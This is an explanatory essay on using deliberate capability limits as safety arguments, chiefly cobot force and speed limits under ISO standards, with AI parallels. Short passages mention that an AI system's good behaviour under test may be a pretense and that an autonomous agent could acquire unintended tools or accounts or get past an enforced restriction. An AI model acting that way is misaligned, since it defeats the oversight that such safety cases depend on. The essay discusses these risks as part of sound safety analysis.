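# Deliberate Capability Limits as Safety Arguments, and Why They Rise over Product Generations

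## How weakness can serve as a safety argument

A capability ceiling is a deliberate limit on what a system can do, used to argue that the system is safe. Examples include a robot arm that cannot push hard enough to break a finger, an AI agent (an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages) whose account cannot write to the company database, and a chatbot that answers only a fixed number of requests an hour. Someone is willing to put each system near people, or things they value, because it is too weak or too restricted to do serious damage. Makers often raise these limits in later versions, and the safety argument may or may not still hold after the change.

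Engineers set out claims of this kind in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation, rail and nuclear power industries have long relied on safety cases. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for military contractors, ties the claim to "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a robot arm can therefore show at most that the arm is safe for a particular use, such as handing tools to adults at a workbench.

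### The four premises

To argue for safety from weakness, a developer has to establish four things:

1. Threshold: the harm in question takes at least a certain capability.
2. Shortfall: the system has less than that.
3. Verification: someone can check the limit.
4. Durability: the limit will hold for the system's whole service life, through updates, new attachments and changes that users make.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues made much the same argument for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), calling it "inability". One premise is that the system will stay incapable even as it learns or people modify it.

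A robot arm from Delft University of Technology shows what the threshold premise looks like with numbers in it. Vermeulen and Wisse (2010), in *Intrinsically Safe Robot Arm*, wanted an arm that could not even cause pain. The lowest pain threshold they found in the medical literature was a pressure of 150 kilopascals, at the temples. They took 100 to be on the safe side, assumed that the arm's soft shell would always touch a person over at least 5 square centimeters, and multiplied:

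100 kPa × 5 cm² = 50 N

Fifty newtons is roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. This threshold depends on the shape of the robot as well as on human skin, because it assumes that the force is spread over 5 square centimeters. A motor that pushes with 20 newtons is below the threshold and exerts 40 kilopascals on that area. On 2 square centimeters, the same force reaches the pressure limit of 100 kilopascals, and on the corner of a metal bracket it far exceeds it.

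Durability is the hardest of the four to establish, because it concerns versions of the system that do not exist yet. The Ministry of Defence standard deals with this by requiring contractors to assess the safety impact of every planned or unplanned change, revise the safety case so that it stays valid, and review it when people operate the equipment outside its declared limits. Durability is even harder to establish for AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. Retraining, new data and wider access to tools all invalidate old evidence about an AI system, and the supplier of the underlying model may change it without telling the company that built a product on it. That company cannot honestly claim durability and can only promise to keep checking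 whether the safety case still holds.

### Three kinds of ceiling

Three robot arms might all be sold with a force limit of 20 newtons, about the weight of two liters of water. The first has a motor too weak to push harder than that. This is an inherent ceiling, which follows from what the system is. The second has a motor that could deliver 200 newtons, but software cuts the current at 20. This is an enforced ceiling, which someone imposes on a system that could do more. Nobody has worked out what the third arm's motor could do, but in a month of tests it never pushed harder than 20 newtons. This is a measured ceiling, which testers infer from what the system failed to do.

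The inherent ceiling is, for the most part, the best kind. Disney Research's *A Passively Safe and Gravity Counterbalanced Anthropomorphic Robot Arm* calls a robot "passively safe" if its actuators are physically unable to move the arms in a way that injures anyone. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), the Malaysian edition of the international standard ISO 12100, tells designers to try such measures, such as a low actuating force or a small moving mass, before they turn to safeguards. It explains that features of the machine itself are likely to stay effective, whereas experience shows that even good safeguards can fail and that people get around them.

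What tends to go wrong with an inherent ceiling is that it caps one quantity while the harm arrives through another. Lens and von Stryk (2012), in *Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction*, tested a 4-kilogram arm with low-power motors that drive the joints through cables and springs. In the posture they tested, motors and gravity together could clamp a hand with at most 24.7 newtons. Then they let the arm strike a force plate at 1.23 meters per second, and the plate registered a peak of 178.5 newtons, seven times the clamping limit, for a few thousandths of a second. The motors had little to do with it. The peak force of a blow depends on the energy *E* that the arm carries and the stiffness *k* of the contact:

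*F* = √(2*kE*)

With a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per meter and 0.28 joules of kinetic energy, the formula gives 168 newtons, close to what Lens and von Stryk measured. During a clamp, the arm's springs could store 2.06 joules, and if all of that went into one blow, the force would be 453 newtons. The researchers judged the measured impact to be well within safety limits, but thought the springs weren't safe on their own and that the arm would need collision detection to let the motors go slack. A design meant to be inherently weak therefore needed an enforced limit as well.

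Gravity can also make an arm with a weak motor dangerous. Vermeulen and Wisse calculated that an 0.8-meter arm carrying 2 kilograms, with a motor just strong enough to hold it level, could swing down and hit someone at 9 meters per second, so they balanced the arm's weight with springs. An arm close to full stretch can turn a small motor torque into a very large pushing force, a hazard they knew about but left for a later prototype. Evidence for an inherent ceiling therefore has to cover every way the machine could cause the harm, and it has to include measurements of the machine as built. When Vermeulen and Wisse measured theirs, the elbow motor was 15 percent stronger than they had calculated.

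An enforced ceiling has all of these problems, and the enforcement itself may also fail. Software can contain errors, a force sensor can drift, and somebody can change the setting. People tend to underrate the last possibility, even though a limit that reduces output gives users a reason to remove it. ISO 12100 tells designers to consider the incentive to defeat a protective measure, for example where it "slows down production", and to establish who can reach the safety-related software, including over a remote connection. Evidence that the arm stayed under 20 newtons in normal running is nearly irrelevant here. The developer needs to show what the arm does when the sensor fails and who can raise the limit from 20 newtons to 60.

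A measured ceiling may be too low if the tests were inadequate. Perhaps nobody ran the motor at full voltage, or gave it a load heavy enough to require more than 20 newtons. To rely on the result, a developer needs evidence that the tests would have revealed a greater force if the motor could produce one. A record of use without accidents can't replace that evidence, since Standards Malaysia's text states that an absence of accidents does not guarantee a low risk. Clymer and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the system is far below the threshold.

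Most claims that an AI model is too weak to be dangerous rest on measurements of what it can do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) treats capability tests as the usual route and mentions arguing from an understanding of the system as a possibility "in theory". A measured limit also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI had placed its GPT-5.6 Sol below the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, but in August 2026 it could not rule that level out for the upcoming Astra, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs with its safeguards off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

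### What the argument does without

People keep using weakness as a safety argument, despite these ways it can fail, because it doesn't require trust in the system's goals or judgment. Clymer and colleagues separate the question of whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe from the question of whether it would if it could. Showing that a capable system wouldn't cause one requires evidence about its behavior in situations no tester has seen, including rare inputs, and for advanced systems it also means addressing the chance that good behavior under test is a pretense. None of that is needed if the system is shown to be incapable of causing a catastrophe. Vermeulen and Wisse wanted the same kind of assurance from hardware. Their arm was meant to be painless under any control signal, even if the control system failed completely. Their force limit of 50 newtons, which is 100 kilopascals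 times 5 square centimeters, would be the same even if the software were buggy or malicious.

The argument still requires some trust, but it shifts that trust from the system to the person who measured the motor and the owner who could replace it. Enforced ceilings on capable software also require a little trust in the system itself, because it might find a way past the restriction. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that a highly autonomous system could obtain tools or accounts that nobody meant to give it. A safety argument that relies on an enforced ceiling must therefore also claim that the AI agent is too weak to defeat the enforcement, and that claim needs the same four premises.

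Weakness also makes a system less useful. The Delft arm was meant to move a load 0.8 meters in 1.5 seconds. It did so on two of three test movements but took about 2.1 seconds on the third. Clymer and colleagues expect tests of inability to give strong assurance for weak AI systems but to stop working for powerful ones. They reason that a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats inability as the argument developers will start with and later have to replace.

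### Weaker than whom

Developers often define the threshold in human terms, arguing that the machine is weaker than a person, so a person can always stop it. This premise is badly underspecified because strength varies between people and situations. An adult can easily hold back 20 newtons with one hand, but a small child may not be able to, especially with a trapped arm. Under Standards Malaysia's text, designers consider the age, size, strength and training of everyone who could foreseeably come near the machine, including visitors and children who know almost nothing about its hazards.

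A system can be weaker than a human in one respect and stronger in another. A person can easily resist the clamping force of Lens and von Stryk's arm, but would probably fail to catch it in mid-swing, because its tip reached 6.88 meters per second in free motion. An AI model might likewise be worse than a human expert at planning an attack but far better at trying ten thousand passwords.

How well a machine's weakness protects people also depends on how much warning they get. In ISO 12100, the factors that affect whether someone can avoid harm include how suddenly it comes, whether the person is aware of the risk, and whether escape is possible. A trained pilot may be easily strong enough to overpower a motor that moves the aircraft's controls, but that strength doesn't help until the pilot understands what the motor is doing, which can take several seconds. Anyone who claims a machine is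 "weaker than humans" therefore has to specify which human, at which task, and how much time that person has to notice.

### Rated limits and effective capability

A rated limit is the figure a maker or operator declares, such as 20 newtons or 100 requests an hour. Effective capability is what the system can do in its real setting, with its tools, attachments and users. The argument from weakness works only if effective capability is too low to cause the harm in question, but the evidence usually concerns the rated limit.

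Suppose a customer fits a knife to the 20-newton arm to cut fruit. Less force is now needed to injure someone, because the blade touches them instead of the 5 square centimeters of soft shell. *Stab-Resistant Polymers*, a review of protective materials, puts the force needed to penetrate human skin at 5 to 30 newtons. *Forces generated in stabbing attacks* cites a higher range, roughly 35 to 55 newtons, and says penetration depends mainly on the radius of the tip. The arm would still be too weak to stab someone by the higher figures, but by the lower ones it could do so with a sharp enough knife, even though its motor, software and data sheet haven't changed.

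People can get more out of an AI model by building programs around it, which Clymer and colleagues call "scaffolding". They doubt that any test team will find the best scaffolding before users do. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from its prompts, its tools and the way people work with it. Users can also combine systems or run many copies of one, so a limit on each account does little to restrict someone with fifty accounts.

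### Telling erosion from a justified increase

Some capability limits should be raised, since the original limit may have been a guess or a better protection may have become available. An increase is justified if, before it takes effect, someone identifies which premise of the safety argument it affects and supplies either new evidence for that premise or another protection, with its own evidence, to replace the one the weakness provided. It is erosion if effective capability rises while the safety claim still depends on the old limit.

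If the maker of the 20-newton arm raises its limit to 45 newtons, the limit is still below the pain threshold of 50, but a motor 15 percent stronger than calculated would push with almost 52. The maker could justify the change by measuring each motor, but not by reusing the old paperwork. If the maker instead raises the limit to 200 newtons and adds a scanner that stops the arm before it touches anyone, the safety argument no longer depends on weakness. That can be justified, provided the scanner gets the scrutiny that the motor no longer needs. Vermeulen and Wisse properly revised their safety argument in a smaller case. When they found that their elbow motor was too strong, they recalculated which parts of the arm were safe to touch and concluded that the elbow needed a larger protective sphere.

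Erosion can also happen when the stated force limit stays the same. Suppose the maker replaces the small motor with a powerful one for smoother motion and sets the software limit at 20 newtons. The data sheet still lists the same limit, but the limit is now enforced by software rather than inherent in the motor, and the old stall measurements apply to a motor that is no longer in the machine. The customer's fruit knife is also a case of erosion, even though the maker changed nothing, because durability was supposed to cover attachments.

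Whether raising a limit is justified depends on the evidence the maker has at the time, not on the motive or the outcome. A company may raise a limit purely to sell faster machines and still justify the increase fully, while a careful engineer may erode one by accident without justifying the change. If a maker raises a limit and collects the evidence two years later, the machine may prove to have been safe all along, but its users will have spent those two years relying on an argument that nobody had checked.

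## 1996 to 2016: force limits for robots that work beside people

### Cobots that could not move themselves

The first cobots, or collaborative robots, had no drive motors. J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University started the project in 1995 with General Motors, where they watched workers guide dashboards and heating units into truck cabs on a moving assembly line. The work tired people quickly and strained their backs, according to Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* (2016). The plant's robots stayed behind fences because they could not detect people.

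Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, described the simplest version of their alternative. A handle sits above a single free-rolling wheel, and the only motor steers the wheel. When someone pushes the handle, a force sensor detects the direction and the computer turns the wheel to match, so the device follows the push as a caster would. At a boundary set in software, the computer turns the wheel parallel to the boundary, and the handle slides along it as if against a rail. Because the person supplies all the power, they wrote, "no amount of malevolent steering" by the computer could make the device move on its own.

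This is one of the clearest examples of an inherent capability limit. A conventional robot could create the same invisible rail, but its joint motors would have to be strong enough to resist both the worker's push and the momentum of the load. Peshkin and Colgate (1999), in *Cobots*, considered motors that strong a safety problem. Their wheel could withstand a sideways push of well over 100 pounds (about 450 newtons) because wheels don't roll sideways.

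The ceiling applied only to self-propelled motion, and people can get hurt in other ways. General Motors built a cobot for taking doors off newly painted car bodies, and it moved with a few pounds of push. A car door moving at walking pace can injure a bystander even when a person set it moving, and a steering fault could send it the wrong way. For surgery, Peshkin and Colgate claimed only that a device unable to move itself removes concern about "some failure modes".

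Later cobots from the same group supplied a little force. Colgate recalled that the team considered powerful motors but decided they were too dangerous. Other companies then applied the word "cobot" to arms with a motor in every joint, and by 2016 it had become a generic term. Colgate had said in *Cobots are kinder, gentler robots* (2002) that cobots "simply can't move on their own at all". That was no longer true of the cobots on sale in 2016, so the original safety argument did not apply to them.

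### One cap for every robot

If a robot arm can move under its own power, the argument that it is safe because it is weak needs a numerical limit. The International Organization for Standardization, or ISO (2006), published a new edition of its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, in June 2006. Engineers usually quote its cap for robots working beside people as 80 watts of mechanical power or 150 newtons of static force, measured at the flange, the plate where the tool attaches.

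A manufacturer can check a cap like this once at the factory and give every customer the same assurance. But it's hard to see what harm the numbers were supposed to prevent. Ten years later, ISO issued separate force limits for clamping each part of the body. By those limits, the old 150-newton cap was too lenient for the face (65 newtons), the abdomen (110), the skull and lower leg (130), and the hand and chest (140), and needlessly strict for the lower arm (160), the pelvis (180), the back (210) and the thigh (220).

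The power limit had a different weakness, which was that a heavy arm could stay within it and still hit someone very hard. Power is force times speed, so an arm moving at 1 meter per second stays within 80 watts as long as its motors push with no more than 80 newtons. Even a heavy arm needs hardly any push to keep moving at a steady speed.

In the 2011 edition, ISO dropped the fixed numbers and relied on a risk assessment of each application. EWI's *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety* (2018) concludes from the 2011 definitions that any robot can be collaborative, because that depends on the task. The cobot maker Universal Robots gave the practical reason in *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step*: the same robot could be welding with a blowtorch one day and moving parts with a soft suction cup the next. Limiting the force at the flange gives a worker little protection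 from a blowtorch.

The objection to a single number was sound, but ISO removed the number before anyone had a good replacement. As Universal Robots acknowledges, the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robots in detail. German accident insurers had issued provisional force and pressure limits in 2009, based on a search of the medical literature, but only as guidance. Until 2016, a company installing a robot had to decide largely for itself how hard the machine could safely hit someone. In terms of the four premises, ISO had withdrawn the old threshold and asked each installer to find a new one. That is better than relying on a number with no basis in injury data, provided the installer is able to find one.

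### Crash tests, and why clamping is worse

Between 2007 and 2009, while the 2006 cap still applied, Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center drove robots into automotive crash-test dummies to study what such collisions do to people. The robots ranged from a 14-kilogram research arm to an industrial robot weighing more than two tonnes. The team scored blows to the head with the head injury criterion, which car testers calculate from the head's acceleration over time.

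At 2 meters per second the light arm scored about 25, while car testers treat 650 as a warning level. Surprisingly, even a very heavy robot at that speed did not reach a dangerous score, as long as the head was free to move. Beyond a certain robot mass, extra mass made almost no difference, because a human head weighs only a few kilograms and soon moves as fast as whatever hit it, which ends the blow. However, the criterion doesn't capture every injury, and the researchers found that heavy robots could break facial bones at speeds where the score looked harmless.

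Clamping changed the result, because a head or chest against a wall can't move away and has to absorb the energy that would otherwise have pushed it along. The robot's mass then matters a great deal, and its motors may keep pushing after the impact. A heavy robot can therefore crush someone at a speed that would be fairly safe in open space.

Trapping a body part is more dangerous when the robot holds a sharp tool. In the 2022 paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld, Haddadin and colleagues explain that a sharp edge may only graze a trapped body part if the contact is brief, but is likely to cut or stab it if the force continues. The cut would be less severe if the body part were free to move.

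Haddadin's group thought the fixed ISO limits were too strict, because nobody had derived them from injury data. Their results give at least as much reason to worry that the limits could be too lenient. A robot that is acceptable in the middle of a room may be unacceptable next to a steel post, and a limit on the robot alone can't account for its surroundings.

### Measuring where pain begins

The German accident insurers also paid for new measurements. A literature review had found no systematic, standardized data on how much pressure it takes to hurt different parts of the body, so a team at the University of Mainz collected some between 2011 and 2014. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66. Of these, 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry.

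They used an automatic algometer, which presses a plunger against the skin with steadily increasing force. The plunger was roughly square, with rounded corners and a surface of about 1.9 square centimeters. Supports kept the volunteer in position while the force rose by 5 newtons per second, or by 2 at sensitive places such as the temple. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure first became slightly painful, and the plunger withdrew. The team did this three times at each of 29 places on the body. A film on the plunger recorded how the pressure was distributed, but it had no sensors at the corners, so the researchers estimated the values there.

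Pain thresholds varied widely from person to person. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, the 10th percentile was 35 and the 90th was 102. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons. Women had lower thresholds than men at every site, metalworkers tended to have higher ones than other volunteers, and age made little difference.

Pressing until people felt pain did very little damage. In 12,047 measurements the researchers saw 16 minor bruises on 10 people, none of them in the first round. They concluded that the onset of pain is a safe limit for clamping healthy people at the places they tested. They did not extend this conclusion to people who are ill, and they had excluded anyone with an increased tendency to bleed. They also left out the eyes, the larynx and women's breasts, and did not test sudden blows.

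The results also showed that total force alone is a poor guide to pain. Most of the force passed through the plunger's corners and edges, and some volunteers felt the pain exactly where the pressure peaked. At the finger pad, the median peak pressure was 185 newtons per square centimeter, about six times what 58 newtons would produce if spread evenly over the plunger. After hearing the early findings, some companies redesigned their edged robot tools with rounded surfaces before ISO had set any limit.

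### Limits by body region

ISO published the new limits in February 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*. It covers four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while someone is near. In hand guiding, a person leads the arm. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot move fast only while people are far enough away for it to stop in time. Power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch someone, but keeps the force and pressure of the contact below set limits. The specification does not apply to applications designed before it came out, and ISO expected the force and power limits to change in later editions.

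It distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that can't get away, from transient contact, in which the robot strikes a body part briefly and the body part recoils. For most of the body, the force limit for transient contact is twice the limit for clamping, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one. For example, a robot may clamp a hand with up to 140 newtons or hit it with up to 280.

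Kirschner and colleagues found that these definitions are ambiguous. In one place the specification classifies a contact by whether the body part is trapped, but elsewhere it also considers how long the force lasts. Suppose a robot hits a hand lying on a table, detects the collision and springs back within a tenth of a second. Because the hand was trapped but only briefly, one reading allows 140 newtons and another allows 280. This ambiguity is serious because clamping was the case that mattered most in the crash tests.

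The origin of the numbers is another problem. According to *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), standards writers selected pressure values from the Mainz data. But *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes most of the specification's limits as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey.

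The force limits don't match the pain that the Mainz volunteers reported. Pressing the Mainz plunger against a finger pad with the permitted 140 newtons would hurt more than nine in ten of them. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, but nine in ten volunteers felt pain at the chewing muscle by 26. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a larger surface spreads the same force more thinly. But the force limit protects people only in combination with the pressure limit, and anyone who checks the force alone may approve a robot with a narrow gripper that hurts nearly everyone it touches.

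### From a force limit to a speed limit

Nobody can set a robot's impact force directly, because it depends on what the robot hits. An installer can limit the robot's speed, so the specification includes a formula for converting between force and speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) give the full derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

The model has a robot of effective mass *m*_R moving at speed *v* toward a body part of effective mass *m*_H, which is at rest. Between them is a spring of stiffness *k*, representing the flesh. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is

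*v*\* = *m*_R *v* / (*m*_R + *m*_H)

At this moment the spring is at its most compressed, and the force is at its peak. The energy in the spring is the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost between them:

*E* = ½*m*_R *v*² − ½(*m*_R + *m*_H)*v*\*² = ½*μv*²

Here *μ* is the reduced mass, given by

1/*μ* = 1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R

A spring under a force *F* holds energy *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two expressions for energy equal to each other and solving for speed gives the limit:

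*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

This is the earlier formula for the force of a blow, *F* = √(2*kE*), solved for speed. The specification defines the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full payload, including the tool. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram payload has an effective mass of 15 kilograms, and one with 90 kilograms of moving parts and a 10-kilogram payload has an effective mass of 55 kilograms.

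Take the back, which has an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 35 newtons per millimeter (35,000 newtons per meter) and a limit of 420 newtons for a brief blow. With the 15-kilogram robot:

*μ* = (40 × 15) / (40 + 15) = 10.9 kg

*v* = 420 / √(10.9 × 35,000) = 0.68 m/s

For the 55-kilogram robot, the reduced mass is 23.2 kilograms and the speed limit is 0.47 meters per second, about 30 percent lower than for the lighter robot.

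The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter and a limit of 280 newtons. The formula allows 1.35 meters per second for the 15-kilogram robot and 1.33 for the 55-kilogram one. As with a free head, robot mass hardly matters because the hand is free to move and the reduced mass can never exceed the mass of the lighter object, which is the hand. Even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 1.32 meters per second.

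The table applies the same calculation to other parts of the body, using values from the specification as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The speeds are for brief blows.

| Body region | Clamping limit (N) | Brief-blow limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, 15 kg robot (m/s) | Speed limit, 55 kg robot (m/s) |
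|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The abdomen has about half the force limit of the back but almost the same speed limit, because it is much softer. The lower legs have the lowest speed limit in the table. A standing person can't easily pull a leg back from a blow, so the specification treats the leg as having the mass of the entire body. An installer who has set the speed for hands therefore still needs to check whether the robot arm could reach anyone's lower legs.

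### What the formula leaves out

The higher speed allowed for the hand applies only when the hand is free to move. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's own mass. The 15-kilogram robot would then reach the 280-newton limit at only 0.26 meters per second, and the 55-kilogram robot at 0.14. Under the clamping limit of 140 newtons, those speeds halve to 0.13 and 0.07.

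The specification handles clamping by lowering the permitted force, but it leaves the masses in the formula unchanged. The 15-kilogram robot could therefore approach a trapped hand at 0.67 meters per second, five times the 0.13 meters per second calculated for a hand that can't move. This seems to me the most serious flaw in the method, because a hand on a workbench is what a cobot is likely to trap.

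A free hand also absorbs very little of the robot's energy. At the permitted 1.33 meters per second, the 55-kilogram robot carries about 48 joules, and compressing the hand to its 280-newton limit takes about half a joule. Zanella and colleagues point out that the remaining energy can cause further motion after the impact. If there is a wall 20 centimeters behind the hand, a second contact there may cause harm even if the first did not.

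The rule for the robot's mass is approximate, because effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, argue that the rule usually overestimates the mass and makes robots needlessly slow. Zanella and colleagues agree that it often does, but warn that in some postures it underestimates the mass and allows the robot to move too fast.

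Benzi and colleagues also object that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't bounce apart, whereas in real collisions they bounce a little. Zanella and colleagues have the better argument here. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, before any bounce, so bouncing can't change the peak.

When pressure is the limiting factor, the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area, so a customer who replaces a gripper pad with one that has half the area should also halve the robot's speed.

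### Is the onset of pain the right threshold?

Pain is a practical threshold partly because researchers can measure it on volunteers, whom they can't ethically injure to find out how much force breaks a bone. The rarity of bruises in Mainz suggests that a pain threshold also leaves some margin before injury, at least for healthy people under slow pressure. KAN (2014), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, discussed a scheme that would class contact below the onset of pain as harmless and begin the injury categories above it.

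Kirschner and colleagues object that pain thresholds don't reflect the potential for injury, while a risk assessment needs to know how severe an injury could be. An installer who knows that 58 newtons starts to hurt a finger still doesn't know whether 80 newtons would bruise it or 800 would break it. A pain limit can therefore slow a robot down a great deal to prevent brief discomfort, without helping the installer judge how badly someone could be hurt if the limit failed.

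Pain thresholds also vary so much between people that any single limit will be wrong for many of them. Contact at the median threshold, for example, would hurt about half the population. The Mainz team knew that fearful people had probably stayed away from the study, but argued that this was acceptable because people who work with cobots are probably less fearful too. That argument is reasonable for a factory, but it is much weaker support for putting the same arm in a kitchen or a care home, where it may touch children or people on blood thinners.

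On balance, pain onset was a sensible choice for slow clamping of healthy workers, which the Mainz team studied. The case for applying it to blows was weaker in 2016, because it relied on a multiplier the Mainz experiments had not tested. The accident insurers later commissioned impact studies to check the estimated multipliers, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*.

DGUV also allows two thresholds, the onset of pain or the onset of injury (swelling or a minor bruise), depending on the collision risk in the application. The choice directly affects productivity because permitted speed is proportional to permitted force. If the injury threshold for some body part were 50 percent higher than the pain threshold, switching to it would let the robot move 50 percent faster without any change to the machine. Only evidence about injuries from blows to that body part could justify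 such an increase, and the Mainz measurements, which used slow pressure, cannot provide it.

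## 2016 to 2026: testing the limits while cobots get faster

### Measuring how hard a robot hits

The speed calculated from the contact formula is only a starting point. Finding out how hard an installed robot hits requires driving it into an instrument that stands in for a person. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) used one with a spring as stiff as ISO's figure for the hand, 75 newtons per millimeter, under a damping pad that imitates flesh. It measures forces from 20 to 500 newtons, a thousand times a second, with an error of at most 3 newtons. They fixed it in place for clamping tests and mounted it on drawer slides to let it recoil when testing blows to a free hand.

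Instruments of this kind compare the peak force in the first half second of an impact with the higher limit (280 newtons for a hand) and any force after that with the lower one (140 newtons). Kirschner and colleagues point out that they do this whether or not the body part could have moved away. In practice, this resolves the ambiguity in the 2016 specification leniently, because a robot may press on a trapped hand with up to 280 newtons as long as the force falls to 140 newtons within half a second.

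The result depends heavily on where the installer puts the instrument. When Kirschner's team moved theirs 10 or 20 centimeters farther out and kept the speed the same, the peak force fell by 21 to 32 percent, depending on the robot. One measurement is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the workspace, so the installer has to find each place where the arm could hit or trap someone and test it for each body part that might be there.

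Kirschner and colleagues needed 0.87 hours to test one body part at one position, including about half an hour of setup and six trials with a change of speed between them. At that rate, testing two body parts at three positions takes 5.2 hours, without measuring pressure. They say the installer has to repeat the validation every time the robot cell changes, and conclude that this makes flexible cells uneconomical.

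A heavier payload, a different gripper, a faster program, a new path, a table moved closer to the arm or a different stop setting can each change the force enough to invalidate the old measurement. The 2025 edition of the robot standard, which Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) analyze in *New standards for industrial robots*, requires manufacturers to tell installers which tests to run after a change of parts or software that could affect the safety functions. But a workshop that changes grippers every week would lose most of a working day to testing each time. Maintaining the durability premise therefore takes a lot of work even when everyone is honest, which gives the workshop a strong incentive to skip the test.

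### The formula against the instrument

Kirschner and colleagues tested a case that the 2016 specification leaves unclear, in which a robot hits a trapped hand and immediately backs off. They used four cobots: Universal Robots' UR10e, Techman's TM5-700, Kuka's LBR iiwa 14 and an arm from Franka Emika. For each, they calculated in three ways the speed at which the formula predicts a force of 280 newtons.

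When the researchers treated the hand as free to move, with a mass of 0.6 kilograms, they got speeds of about 1.25 meters per second. They didn't test at those speeds because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their instrument could take.

Treating the hand as infinitely heavy gave 0.28 to 0.40 meters per second. This is the cautious version, and all four robots still exceeded the limit in the central test position, with peaks of 289 newtons for the Franka arm, 316 for the UR10e, 368 for the Kuka and 427 for the Techman. (The paper's text puts the UR10e more than 100 newtons over the limit, which doesn't match the 316 in its table.)

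The third way replaced the specification's rough rule for the robot's mass with a value calculated from the arm's posture. Only the Franka arm had a good enough model for this. Its effective mass was 2.9 kilograms instead of 5.5, which raised the permitted speed to 0.55 meters per second. At that speed, the arm hit the instrument with 413 newtons. This counts against the criticism that the specification's mass rule makes robots needlessly slow, since force was predicted less accurately with the better mass estimate.

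The team also concluded that the formula is too strict for the back, where most measured forces were well below the limit of 420 newtons. That conclusion is doubtful. The cautious speeds listed for the back are the same as those for the hand, although the back is less than half as stiff and has a higher limit. For the Franka arm at 0.40 meters per second, the formula with the back's stiffness gives

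*F* = *v*√(*μk*) = 0.40 × √(5.54 × 35,000) = 176 N

and the instrument recorded 191. The forces were low because the robot was moving slowly, and the formula was again slightly too optimistic.

The formula describes a passive mass running into a spring, whereas a real arm has motors that keep pushing until the controller detects the collision. Kirschner and colleagues think a proper model would need to include the arm's sensitivity to contact, its force thresholds and its braking distance, all of which vary with posture. They recommend replacing the formula for this kind of contact with maps, measured once for each robot model, that show the expected force at each speed and position. An installer could pick a starting speed from the map and finish with a few measurements on site.

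### A setting that matters more than padding

Svarny's team recorded 2,250 impacts with three robots, with and without Airskin, a soft cover that senses pressure and can signal the robot to stop. Two of the researchers worked for Airskin's maker, Blue Danube Robotics. When the measuring instrument was free to recoil, the padding alone cut the peak force by about 40 percent on the UR10e and 46 percent on a small Kuka cobot. Turning the sensor on made no difference.

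In clamping tests on the UR10e, padding alone lowered the peak by only 6 percent on average. The reduction was 10 percent with the sensor connected to the robot's "safeguard stop", which the researchers call the recommended connection, and 56 percent with it connected to the "emergency stop". The robot reacted about equally fast in both cases, so the difference came from how it behaved once it had started to stop. An installer could therefore lose most of the protection by wiring the cover to the wrong input, with no visible difference in the arm.

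Svarny and colleagues found that in some configurations a robot could move up to four times as fast as the formula allows and still comply. The best configurations had a soft cover that detects a touch of a few newtons and triggers a hard stop. Kirschner's robots had to detect the collision themselves, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

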